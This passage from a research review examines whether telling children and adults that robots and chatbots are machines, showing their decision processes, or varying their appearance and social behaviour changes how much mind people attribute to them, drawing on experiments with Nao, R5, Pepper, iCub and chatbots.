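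The experimenter backed up some of her remarks with demonstrations. She had the child answer one of Nao's questions with "pizza" and pointed out that Nao couldn't respond properly, because its computer only had sentences about fries or pancakes. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on as before.

A second researcher then interviewed each child in another room. Children gave most answers on a scale from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The table's last column gives the effect size (partial eta squared), which here is the share of the variation in children's scores that depended on which remarks they had heard.

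| What the children rated | Unrelated remarks | Remarks about Nao's limits | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, chooses and has emotions (1–5) | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| Nao is like a person, not a machine or a fake (1–5) | 3.53 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Nao is alive (1–5) | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao is like me (1–5) | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| Nao is like a human (1) or a machine (9) | 5.03 | 6.00 | 8% |
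| I can trust Nao (1–5) | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| It felt like being with a person (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| Nao is my friend (closeness, 1–5) | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not significant) |

The drop in the first row is almost half the length of the scale. But the items on that scale closely resembled what the experimenter had said. Children rated the statement "Nao can think for itself" after hearing her say that it couldn't, and rated whether Nao could be happy and angry after hearing that it couldn't be happy or sad.

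Van Straten and colleagues foresaw this problem and used the second scale as a check. The check is only partial, because the experimenter had told the children that Nao was a machine, and one of the scale's four items was that Nao is like a machine.

The children's overall rating of Nao on the scale from human to machine moved by about one point out of a possible eight. Even after 14 remarks, they put Nao closer to the middle of the scale than to the machine end. Van Straten and colleagues infer that children may not think of a humanoid robot as more like a machine than a human, even when they understand that it lacks human capacities. The drawings at the ends of the scale may also have affected the ratings. One end showed a man and a woman, and the other showed a laptop. Nao has a head, arms and legs, so a child who judged by looks could have put it near the people while believing that it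 had no mind.

The feeling of being with a person barely changed either. Children who mostly denied that Nao could think or have emotions still tended to agree that talking to it had felt like talking to a real person. The dual model of Złotowski and colleagues would predict this, because in that model information corrects a considered judgment more easily than an automatic impression. But the children reported their impressions in an interview afterwards, so their answers don't directly measure an automatic response.

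The drop in trust is harder to interpret. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought Nao less kind and honest, or felt that it had kept quiet about its limits. One trust item was whether Nao could keep a secret, and children who had just learned that people decide what goes into its computer had some reason to doubt that it could. Bryson worries that families forget a robot can transmit what it hears, so she would welcome less trust of that kind. Trust remained fairly high in both groups.

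### Why the results conflict

Van Straten and colleagues explain the conflict with the earlier studies by proposing that children think a robot can have a mind even though people build and control it. If so, telling children that a robot is a machine doesn't contradict their beliefs about its feelings, but telling them that it has no feelings does.

Other studies support the first part of this account. In the experiment by Kory Westlund and colleagues, 84% of the children said that a person had made the robot, yet all who answered thought it could be happy. In *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues use the term "agentic animism" for treating a robot as an artefact that has psychological properties but not biological ones. A child who thinks this way already knows that the robot is a machine, so she learns nothing new when it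 is labelled as one, and she doesn't think something has to be alive to have feelings.

The second part, that capacity disclosure works where status disclosure fails, has weaker support because the experimenter's script mixed the two. The first ten of the 14 remarks all referred to machines, computers, or the plastic and wires inside Nao. Some barely concerned its mind, such as the remark that Nao could dance only because someone had put the rules of the dance into its computer. The children therefore received status disclosure, capacity disclosure and some disclosure of workings together, and the experiment shows that the combination changed their answers but not which part was responsible.

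The package was also much bigger than the intervention by Kory Westlund and colleagues, who changed a few words in one introduction. Hearing "it's only a machine" 14 times might also have had an effect.

The studies also asked different kinds of questions, as van Straten and colleagues acknowledge. Turkle and colleagues asked children open-ended questions about whether a robot was alive, while Kory Westlund and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions. A child who goes from being sure that a robot can be sad to thinking that it can be a little sad would change her answer on a five-point scale, but she would still answer yes to a yes-or-no question.

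None of these experiments ran a cleaner test, which would randomly assign children to hear only that the robot is a machine, only that it has no feelings, both, or neither, and then ask them all the same questions.

### Showing the operator, and letting the robot explain

The remarks in the 2020 experiment did not mention that a research assistant in the same room was secretly controlling Nao, and most of the children never noticed. *The wizard and I* (2022) tested what happens when children know about the operator. 168 children aged 7 to 10 each met Nao once, with the remote control either open or hidden. The researchers also varied whether the robot described itself.

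Seeing the remote control made children rate Nao as less autonomous and less humanlike. It didn't affect how alive the robot seemed, how much it felt like company, how close the children felt to it, or how much they trusted it. The only effect of the robot's self-description was that children saw it as less similar to themselves.

So showing children how a robot works can reduce anthropomorphism even in those older than six, though neither the Cog demonstration nor the button press showed this. This casts some doubt on the idea that children change their minds only when someone lists what a robot lacks. The effect may depend on which part of the workings they see. Looking through Cog's cameras explains how it finds a bright shirt to look at, while seeing Nao's operator suggests that someone else is producing its words when it talks about being happy.

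*Transparent robots* (2023) compared 276 children aged 8 to 10, some of whom heard the robot itself say that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Those children trusted the robot less and felt less close to it than the others did. The 2020 team had chosen not to have the robot deliver this information, partly because children find an adult more credible and partly because a robot that explains its own limits seems to have self-knowledge, one of the capacities the children were supposed to learn it lacked.

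Children who heard the robot's statements anthropomorphised it less and saw it as less similar to themselves, and both changes went with feeling less close to it. Only the drop in anthropomorphism went with lower trust. This pattern fits the idea that seeing less of a mind in the robot weakened the bond, but it doesn't prove the order of events, because the researchers did not manipulate anthropomorphism separately.

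Closeness may have fallen this time because the message came from the robot. Being told that a new friend doesn't care about you may affect you more when the friend says it than when an adult does. The difference between the two studies' results may also be partly statistical. Closeness was already slightly lower among the children who heard about Nao's limits in 2020, and a study with almost twice as many children can detect a smaller drop.

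The 2023 result qualifies a conclusion Caroline van Straten drew from her earlier experiments. In a University of Amsterdam announcement of her doctoral thesis, she said that children may see robots as potential friends regardless of what they know about the robots' limitations. If so, it may be possible to get the benefits of such friendships without deceiving anyone, a question Bryson had wanted experiments to settle. The 2020 results support van Straten's view, since children who had heard 14 times about Nao's limits still gave it 3.75 out of 5 for closeness. But honesty may weaken the friendship somewhat when it comes from the robot.

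### Whether the children believed what they heard

All three Dutch experiments relied on what children said after a single meeting. In the 2020 experiment, the interview immediately followed 12 minutes in which an adult corrected the child's impression of the robot, and nobody repeated the questions a week later. Van Straten and colleagues think it unlikely that children answered to please the researchers, because the questions were not sensitive and had no obviously desirable answers. Their argument is hard to accept for the scale on which Nao's score fell furthest, because a child who has just heard that Nao can't think for itself has good reason to think "no" is the right answer when another adult asks whether it can.

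The children weren't only repeating what they had been told, though. The experimenter never said that Nao wasn't alive, but the average score for being alive still fell by more than a point. The children must have inferred this themselves, although it is an easy inference from being told that Nao is a machine. If they had been giving the answers they thought the adults wanted, their ratings of Nao on the scale from human to machine should have moved much further than they did.

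The effect of even a sincere answer may not last. A child who takes a robot home will hear it greet her every morning, with no experimenter around to explain that it doesn't know she is there. Kory Westlund and colleagues suggested testing whether the effects of an introduction persist over several sessions, and *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) still lists long-term research among the most pressing needs. Without such research, we can't tell whether children need one explanation or regular reminders.

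### Robots and chatbots that can hold a conversation

In the 2020 study, the experimenter told the child that the Nao robot couldn't react to what a child says, and the robot supported her claim by failing in just that way when the child said "pizza". A robot running on a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, could chat about pizza. The experimenter could still tell the child that it has no feelings, but the claim that it can't react to what a child says would be false. The large effects found in 2020 might therefore be smaller with newer robots, because their behaviour contradicts what a sceptical adult says more convincingly.

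Most recent evidence on talking machines comes from studies of chatbots. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 read two conversations in which a chatbot comforts a student whose group ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot says it cares and is proud of her. In the other, it mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings and gives similar advice in a more informational tone. On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the second chatbot as less humanlike (3.30 against 4.03), less trustworthy (3.64 against 3.95) and less emotionally close (2.83 against 3.62).

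The two conversations differed in almost every line, not just in the sentence disclosing that the AI has no feelings. The warmer chatbot also claimed to have feelings, so the ratings may show the effect of that claim rather than of the denial. A fairer test would add the denial to the warm conversation and change nothing else. The denial also says that the AI "knows" being ignored can be upsetting, so it attributes knowledge to the AI while denying it feelings.

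The study suggests that the users who most need disclosure may not choose it. About two-thirds of the adolescents who gave a clear answer preferred the warm chatbot, and 14% preferred the one that mentioned its lack of feelings. On average, those who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the other. Kim and colleagues measured all this at one time, so they can't say whether unhappy adolescents are drawn to warm chatbots for comfort or for some other reason.

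Outside experiments, children often know what a chatbot is and treat it socially anyway. Jayathilake and Ma reviewed 35 studies of children and chatbots based on language models, and eight described what the reviewers call "dual consciousness". A child may correctly say that people programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it feels happy. Some children can predict when it will remind them that it is an AI. The reviewers see this as a willing suspension of disbelief rather than confusion. That may be right for many children, but a child who was unsure would also ask a chatbot whether it is happy. Some children in the reviewed studies explained a chatbot's silence by saying that it was hungry, tired or scared.

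Children in the Cog and Kismet study similarly took a robot's failure to respond as a sign that it disliked them. *ELLA* (2026) describes a more recent robot, which uses a language model to help young children practise talking at home. When a loose cable stopped it from tilting its head, one girl kept repeating her answers because she wasn't sure it had heard her. *ELLA* recommends that robots explain such failures as technical problems, so that children don't take them as a refusal to talk. One suggested explanation is "I'm having trouble hearing with the noise". A child who hears this learns what went wrong at the moment she wonders about it. Another is "I'm thinking...", which could encourage the belief that the experimenter in 2020 was trying to correct.

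Which information matters may also depend on what a child uses the machine for. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites earlier work in which children's trust in talking agents such as Alexa shifted most when they learned where the agent got its information. This kind of trust concerns the agent's answers, so a child could lose it and still think that Alexa likes her.

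## Does showing how a robot works make it seem less like a thinking thing?

Children who saw somebody operating Nao by remote control rated it as less humanlike, but many robots choose their own actions and have no operator to reveal. Showing people how such a robot works means showing them how it chooses. The main experiments on this with adults come from the University of Bath, where Bryson worked with the roboticists Robert Wortham and Andreas Theodorou. In their first experiment, people who could watch a robot's decisions on a screen were more likely to say that it was thinking, although the researchers had expected them to describe it less in mental terms.

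### A robot with its priorities on a screen

The robot, R5, is a cheap tracked vehicle with a moving head. It searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) describes R5's control program as a set of six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. The table lists them from highest priority to lowest.

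| Drive | What triggers it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed, and R5 is beside an obstacle, where nobody will trip over it | Shuts down for a fixed period to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, perhaps because R5 is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
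| Detect Human | R5 has travelled some distance since it last confirmed a person, has an obstacle ahead and senses heat | Moves about and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors pick up something very close | Backs away and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, steering past obstacles |

Suppose R5 is roaming and approaches a woman's legs. On the screen, the box for Roam is glowing. The legs register as an obstacle, and the heat sensor responds. If R5 has gone far enough since it last confirmed a person, these readings trigger Detect Human, which outranks Roam. The box for Detect Human lights up, and R5 starts moving about and flashing its lights. This is meant to get the woman to move, because movement keeps the heat sensor active, which counts as confirmation that a person is there, even if the movement comes from a dog. Without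 the screen, she would have to guess why the robot was flashing at her.

### The video and the science centre

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also showed the drives lighting up in time with the robot's behaviour. Nobody explained the display to them. The researchers had matched the two groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and programming experience.

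Everyone then said whether the robot was thinking (yes or no) and rated its intelligence from 1 to 5. They also explained in their own words what R5 was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher who did not know which video each participant had seen scored each explanation out of two.

In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol sat beside the pen and watched R5 itself for at least three minutes. A large monitor showed the drives during some periods and was off during others.

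| | Video only | Video with display | In person, display off | In person, display on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |

The display improved understanding in both experiments (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 in Bristol), but some people who saw it still made strange mistakes. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an early report on the video experiment, quotes a viewer with a science or engineering degree who had seen the display and wondered whether R5 was going to throw something into a bucket.

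The result for thinking is much weaker. In the video experiment, 15 of 23 people with the display said that R5 was thinking, compared with 8 of 22 without it. This difference only just reached significance (p = 0.050), and if one of those 15 had said no, the p-value would have been about 0.10. In Bristol the difference was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.50). Rated intelligence did not change significantly in either experiment.

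In the two experiments combined, 21 of the 50 people who did not see the display said the robot thinks, compared with 30 of the 50 who did. Combining them is crude, because watching a video differs from sitting beside a robot, but the totals are roughly compatible with anything from no change to a rise of more than 35 percentage points, and hardly with a large fall. So people can understand a robot much better without becoming less inclined to say that it thinks. It is still uncertain whether such a display reliably makes them more inclined to say so.

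### Why more people might have said yes

Wortham and colleagues think the display surprised people. Most of us find it easy to cross a room without bumping into things, so we may assume it takes a robot little work. Someone who sees R5's drives switching on and off every few seconds learns that the robot is doing more than they assumed. If Wortham and colleagues are right, saying that R5 is thinking could be a reasonable response to new information rather than an error caused by the display.

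The labels may also have contributed. "Protect Motors" and "Detect Human" sound like motives, and "Sleep" is something animals do. A person who reads "Detect Human" as the lights flash learns what the robot is trying to achieve, which she needs to know to take the intentional stance. The screen could instead have shown that a heat reading had passed a threshold and started a light sequence. The researchers did not compare different labels, so the size of any effect is unknown.

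The philosopher Andrés Páez expected this sort of display to have the opposite effect. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020), he argues that showing the structure of a robot's software makes it hard to think of the robot as having humanlike mental states. That might still be true of a display full of sensor readings and rules, but R5's audience saw mainly the top level of the program, in everyday words, because the researchers had hidden the lower levels for clarity.

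People often use "thinking" loosely about machines, so a participant who said R5 was thinking may have meant only that it was processing information, which it was. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people often reserve "intelligence" for conscious decisions, which might explain why the display did not change the intelligence ratings. They also did not ask whether R5 could feel anything, so their results cannot show whether the display affects the belief that a robot is sad or in pain.

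In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2016), the team later called it encouraging that a robot can be transparently a machine and still engage people, who credit it with intelligence and thinking. This fits Bryson's view that engagement does not require deception, but the team had originally expected transparency to reduce such descriptions. If saying that R5 thinks is a mistake, the display failed to correct it, but if it is harmless, a transparency rule should be judged by its effect on more specific beliefs, such as whether the robot needs anything from its owner.

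### Later versions of the experiment

Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, asked the same question about thinking when they tested a phone app that overlaid R5's drives on a live picture of the robot. Of the 45 participants, 41 answered the question, and the app made no detectable difference to their answers (p = 0.88). This is another reason to think the rise in the video experiment may have been chance, although people in this study saw the robot in person and fewer of them had a technical background.

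The app did change some other impressions. On five-point scales, people who used it rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39) and livelier (4.14 against 3.30). Rotsidis and colleagues also report that app users found R5 friendlier, but they are inconsistent about which average belongs to which group. The standard questionnaire they used has about two dozen items, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. Still, one would not expect a display of R5's machinery to make it seem more alive. Perhaps it did so because the glowing boxes gave people more activity to watch, even while R5 itself was doing little.

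In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had R5 announce its decisions aloud instead of showing them on a display, which helps only people who are looking at it. People's understanding improved about as much as it had with the display, and the speech had no significant effect on their emotional responses.

Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), also used larger online samples. People who watched the talking robot on video became much more confident that they understood its behaviour. Wortham suggests that talking robots might therefore deceive us more easily than silent ones. Average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of his experiments, so a confident observer could still be badly wrong.

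Wortham also put a simple bee-like cover on the robot. People found it more intelligent and likeable than the plain version, although the two behaved almost identically. They also understood the covered robot better, perhaps because they watched it more closely, but the display improved their understanding less than it did with the plain robot. Wortham thinks the cover drew attention away from the display. This is a practical problem for the fourth principle, because a vulnerable user may ignore explanations from the robots most likely to charm her.

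R5 has no face, and a display might work differently on a humanoid robot. In *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots*, Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues (2024) describe a pilot study in which some people could see the goals of Pepper, a humanoid robot, on a display. Their preliminary finding was that these people may attribute more agency to the robot. This is consistent with the video experiment, but the researchers present it only as a basis for a larger study.

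In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023) had each participant work with the robot Pepper to lay a virtual table on a tablet. Pepper replied aloud to what people did, and in one group it followed its replies with remarks to itself, which the researchers call inner speech. They conclude that these remarks made Pepper seem more animate and more intelligent.

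This evidence about transparency has two problems. First, many people assigned to the comparison group dropped out after the first questionnaire, leaving 18 compared with 33 in the other group, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Second, Pepper gave information about its decisions by talking to itself, as people do, so the speech may have worked as a social cue regardless of what it disclosed.

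### Explanations that sound like thoughts

Many robots will explain themselves in words, and their designers have to choose whether to describe a mechanism or something like a state of mind. Páez worries about the growing preference for explanations that describe a state of mind. Some researchers have built systems that explain an action as a person who had done the same thing might, without trying to represent how the machine chose it. Páez says these explanations are easier to follow but, strictly speaking, false. People may also expect them. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), participants often expected humanlike explanations even from the robot that looked least like a person.

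Many chatbots now do something similar by displaying a passage of "thinking" before they answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested how the content of this passage affects people. In the study, 234 Americans described two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. For five seconds before each reply, one group saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and supportive. Another saw a statement that it aimed to give expert, evidence-based guidance, and the rest saw no thinking. The instructions for generating the advice were the same for everyone.

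Compared with a chatbot that showed no thinking, one that showed emotional statements scored higher on perceived empathy (56 versus 46 out of 100) and warmth (4.7 versus 4.0 out of 7). The expert statements did not significantly raise either score, but they raised scores for understanding and trust. So the wording mattered, not only the appearance of thinking. Several people who saw the emotional version compared the chatbot to a friend or called it "real" or "human", while others found it fake or patronising.

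These ratings don't show that people came to believe the chatbot had feelings. Cox and colleagues asked about that belief at the end of the study, and the three groups' answers did not differ significantly. They report this as a check that the groups were comparable. But because people answered after the conversations, the result also suggests that a display of warmth can change how a chatbot seems to people without changing what they believe about it.

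The displayed statements also did not reveal how the chatbot had arrived at its advice, because the researchers generated them separately. R5's display, by contrast, highlighted each drive as the control program ran it. In the World Economic Forum article, the Bath team wanted explanations built into a robot's low-level code so that the robot could report only what it was really doing.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that the thinking commercial chatbots display often fails this standard. A language model can answer more accurately if it generates intermediate text first, but studies have found that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Users may see only a summary of it, or a label such as "reflecting". Lack and colleagues think that phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" invite people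 to treat the system as a mind, and they want developers to discourage the use of such text as an explanation. They did not test this on users, but if they are right, disclosure could backfire by giving people a misleading account of the machine and more reason to see a mind in it.

Removing the mental language may not be enough. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tried to make it obvious that a chatbot was a machine by showing people ten answers to the same question at once, which no human partner would produce. They found no significant effect on anthropomorphism, though with 19 participants they could have missed a moderate one. One participant took the variety as a sign that the system was "really knowledgeable". The ten answers, like R5's busy display, gave people more output to be impressed by.

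None of these studies gave people the same accurate information about a robot in both mental and mechanical language, and then asked separately about its ability to think and its ability to feel. That comparison would show whether R5's labels mattered.

Adults' beliefs about robot minds do seem to change when someone addresses the subject directly. In one experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video arguing either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they could not. Those who saw the first video then rated the possibility at 6.36 out of 10, and those who saw the second rated it at 3.02. Because the experiment compared two opposing arguments, we can't tell how far the sceptical video lowered anyone's belief. But both videos addressed consciousness, which R5's display never mentioned. A viewer could learn all six of R5's drives and still have no information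 about whether it was conscious.

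## How do appearance, function and social cues compare with being told?

The two videos in *Anti Robot Speciesism* changed what people believed about robot minds, but the persuasion was unusually forceful because each participant then had to write down why the speaker's arguments were probably true. *Anti Robot Speciesism* also didn't vary what a robot looked like or did, so we can't tell whether a friendlier robot would have moved people as much as the argument. An experiment that varies only the robot can't make that comparison either. To compare telling with the other influences Prescott has in mind, researchers need to vary both what people are told and the robot in one experiment, assign people to the combinations at random, and ask everyone the same questions.

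### Reading a two-by-two experiment

In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) had 99 people at a Swedish university each play the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three poles, with the robot Nao. Before the game, half read a description meant to suggest that Nao had a good deal of mind, and half read one meant to suggest that it had little. The researchers designed both descriptions to convey the same facts.

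Nao then behaved in one of two ways. The social version said "we", waved, nodded, scratched its head, looked back and forth between the player and the puzzle, and said it really enjoyed the game. The non-social version looked only at the puzzle, repeated stock phrases and told the player she was the 27th person to play. Afterwards, everyone rated Nao's mental capacities from 1 (not capable at all) to 5 (extremely capable).

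| Average rating | Low-mind description | High-mind description | Both descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-social behaviour | 2.15 | 2.48 | 2.31 |
| Social behaviour | 2.47 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| Both behaviours | 2.31 | 2.50 | 2.40 |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes, ignoring the other. Social behaviour and the high-mind description each raised the average from 2.31 to 2.50. At face value, the description and Nao's behaviour mattered equally.

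An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The description made a difference of 0.33 points when Nao was non-social but only 0.07 when it was social. Behaviour also mattered much less under the high-mind description, so the results fit equally well with social behaviour overriding the description or the high-mind description overriding behaviour. Three of the combinations scored about 2.5, and only the non-social robot with the low-mind description scored lower. If that pattern is real, a low-mind description helps only when the robot is also non-social.

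None of these effects reached statistical significance, so the pattern may not be real. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the true main effect of either factor could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5 points, and the estimate of the interaction is twice as uncertain.

A decisive label would lead people to give the robot about the same low rating whatever it did, which is a stricter test than having the larger main effect. The low-mind column would then show something like 1.2 in both rows, but both ratings are above 2, and the social robot's is higher. So there is no sign here that the description was decisive, but it was also mild, since a single paragraph is much weaker than the 14 remarks the Dutch children heard about Nao. The difference in behaviour was mild too, because both versions of Nao had a face, talked and could solve the puzzle.

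Wallkötter and colleagues had expected clearer results because both factors had affected ratings in online experiments. In one, 77 people saw a picture of Nao with one of the descriptions, and the description shifted their ratings by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, roughly three times as much as in the lab. In another, 62 people watched videos of Nao playing and rated the non-social version 1.79 and the social version 2.39.

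The researchers tentatively suggest that a real encounter gives people many more things to judge a robot by, so each one has less effect. Timing could also explain why the description had less effect in the lab. Online participants read it on the same page as the questionnaire, but lab participants played a whole game before answering. A leaflet in a robot's box would have the same problem, because the owner may read it months before wondering whether the robot is sad.

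The contrast between online and real settings is uncertain. The researchers tested directly whether the effects were smaller in the lab and found no significant difference for either the description (p = .069) or the behaviour (p = .107).

### Labels that tell people whether a human is involved

Some labels have much larger effects. In another experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism*, 301 people saw a photograph of a pharmacy employee and rated, from 0 to 10, how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul.

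| Photograph | What the researchers called it | Consciousness and soul |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | A human | 8.60 |
| The same woman | An advanced humanoid robot | 1.68 |
| Erica, an actual humanoid robot | A robot | 0.90 |

Changing the label on the same photograph changed the ratings by almost 7 points, while changing the photograph and keeping the robot label changed them by less than 1. The study didn't test Erica described as a human, but the label was still close to decisive, because a perfectly human appearance made little difference to the ratings of anything people believed to be a robot. In a further experiment, the researchers told people that the robot would also move like a human and pass as one in long conversations. People still rated it only 1.72 on a similar set of qualities, compared with 7.01 for the human.

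These results count heavily against Prescott's stronger claim, that transparency makes no difference. But participants saw photographs and read about what the robot could do, which is different from watching it act or talking with it. The 7-point drop was also measured against people who thought they were looking at a human. Hardly anyone who buys a robot seal thinks it is a person, so labelling it a machine would not produce that drop.

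Labels may also work when they come late. In a third experiment, some people rated a supposedly human shop assistant and then learned that it was a robot. They then rated again how comfortable they would be in the shop and how likely they would be to visit or recommend it. Their average was 5.53, close to the 5.67 from people who had known from the start and below the 6.44 from people who thought the assistant was human. But nobody had spent any time with the assistant, so they had no chance to become attached to it before learning that it was a robot.

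Beliefs can affect quick reactions as well as considered ratings. People usually respond faster to a target if a face has just looked towards it. In *I See What You Mean* (2012), Wiese and colleagues found that this effect was larger with pictures of human faces than with pictures of robot faces. They then changed only what people believed about the faces. According to *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a robot face had as large an effect as a human one when people believed that a human controlled it. When people believed that the human face belonged to a mannequin, its effect was as small as the robot's. How strongly people followed the gaze therefore depended on what they believed about the face rather than how it looked. A follow-up study found that such beliefs also affected brain activity about a tenth of a second after the target appeared.

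This is some evidence against the idea that information corrects only slow, considered judgments. But physical cues can change the same reaction. In Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, people sat opposite iCub, a childlike humanoid that they all knew was a robot. It looked towards one of two screens. If iCub had first made eye contact, people in Italy responded 14 milliseconds faster to a letter on the screen it had looked at than to one on the other screen. If it had avoided their eyes, the advantage was 5 milliseconds. In Singapore, the advantage was 17 milliseconds with eye contact and 11 without it.

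Marchesi and colleagues note that eye contact does not have this effect when people see the robot's face only on a computer screen. Experiments that use pictures may therefore underestimate the effect of a robot in the room, which is another reason for caution about the pharmacy photographs.

Describing how a robot works can also change how people respond to it. In a joint Simon task, two partners sit side by side and each responds to a different signal. People tend to respond more slowly when their signal appears on the partner's side, which suggests that they keep the partner's action in mind. *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality* describes a study by Stenzel and colleagues in which the partner was a robot that pressed a button with its finger. Some people were told that a neural network in the robot's body decided when to press, using input from its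 cameras. Others were told that a computer outside the robot sent it a fixed sequence of signals. The robot looked and moved the same in both cases, but only people given the first description showed this slowing.

According to *The joint Simon effect*, the apparent success of telling people how the robot worked may have little to do with minds. The second description presented the computer, rather than the robot, as the cause of the button press, so people may have stopped treating the robot as the thing that was acting.

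Research on virtual characters has compared beliefs with cues for longer than research on robots has. In *It doesn't matter what you are!* (2010), von der Pütten and colleagues told participants that either a person or a computer controlled an on-screen character, and varied whether the character gave feedback while they spoke. The feedback affected participants' judgments and behaviour, but their beliefs about who was in control did not. *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox and colleagues, 2015) pooled many comparisons of these two beliefs and found that people generally responded more strongly to characters they thought a person controlled. The pooled result is better evidence that belief matters on average, but the 2010 experiment shows that a cue can matter more in a particular setting.

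### How much does appearance add?

Someone who buys a robot normally knows that it is a machine. The question in her case is how far the robot's appearance, behaviour and function can still affect the mind she attributes to it.

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots. The robots were Toyota's one-armed Human Support Robot, which scores 10 out of 100 on a standard index of human likeness; Nao, which scores 46; and Nadine, an android that closely resembles a woman and scores 97. Everyone read that the robot worked autonomously around the house, then wrote the explanations they would expect it to give for actions such as watering a plant or making coffee.

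Explanations that implied mental capacities made up 64% of the total for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. These robots span almost the whole human-likeness index, but the share rose by only 10 percentage points. People also mentioned sensors and scanning more often for the Toyota robot than for the other two.

The percentages are high partly because Kopecka and Such counted answers like "To keep the plant healthy" as desires and "The fridge was empty" as perceptions. Only four of nearly 1,900 classified explanations mentioned a feeling, such as a robot being fed up with staying indoors. People seldom expected even an android to claim feelings, which is the sort of claim that the makers of the sad robot puppy would rely on.

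According to Kopecka and Such, an earlier study by Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016) found that people credited robots with mental capacities only once the robots looked human enough, and that attribution then rose with further human likeness. There was no such threshold in the explanations, since even the Toyota robot prompted plenty of mental language.

Kopecka and Such suggest two reasons for the difference. First, Martini and colleagues gave people no information about what the robots could do, whereas a robot that runs a household seems to need goals and perceptions. If this explains the difference, people describe a robot in mental terms more because of its job than its face. Second, Martini and colleagues asked directly about mental capacities, and people may deny in a direct answer what they take for granted when explaining a robot's actions. If so, a direct question may miss the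 impression of a mind that even a plain-looking robot creates.

Złotowski (2015), in *Understanding Anthropomorphism in the Interaction Between Users and Robots*, also found that anthropomorphism did not simply increase with human appearance when people dealt with actual robots. A rule limiting how human a robot may look might therefore achieve less than intended, at least for robots that everyone can recognise as robots.

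### Watching films with iCub

Two more experiments with iCub provide some of the most direct evidence that behaviour matters. In *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2021), people sat beside the robot and watched three short documentary clips. For some of them, iCub introduced itself, asked their name, made eye contact and invited them to watch. An experimenter triggered these greetings remotely. During the clips, iCub reacted with sounds and expressions of sadness, awe or happiness.

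For others, iCub kept its cameras off and talked about calibrating itself. At the same moments in the clips, it beeped and made repetitive movements of its head, neck and torso.

The researchers measured the effect with a questionnaire introduced in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* It has 34 sets of photographs of iCub performing actions, each with a mechanical description at one end of a slider and a mental one at the other. In an example from the American Psychological Association's *Human-like robots may be perceived as having mental states*, iCub picks a tool, and the two descriptions are that it "grasped the closest object" and that it "was fascinated by tool use". Scores range from 0, for choosing the mechanical end every time, to 100, for always choosing the mental end. People completed half the questionnaire before meeting iCub and the other half afterwards.

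Marchesi and colleagues later repeated the experiments in Singapore:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, humanlike behaviour | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| Italy, mechanical behaviour | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Singapore, humanlike behaviour | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Singapore, mechanical behaviour | 43.9 | 43.0 |

Scores rose significantly after the humanlike session but not after the mechanical one. The increase in Singapore was about half the increase in Italy, but the researchers found no significant difference between the countries.

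All of these people could see that iCub was a robot, yet a few minutes with it made them describe it in more mental terms. This supports Prescott's weaker claim that knowing a robot's nature doesn't settle how people see it. But even in Italy, the average ended only just past the middle of the scale, so people were still choosing between the two kinds of description.

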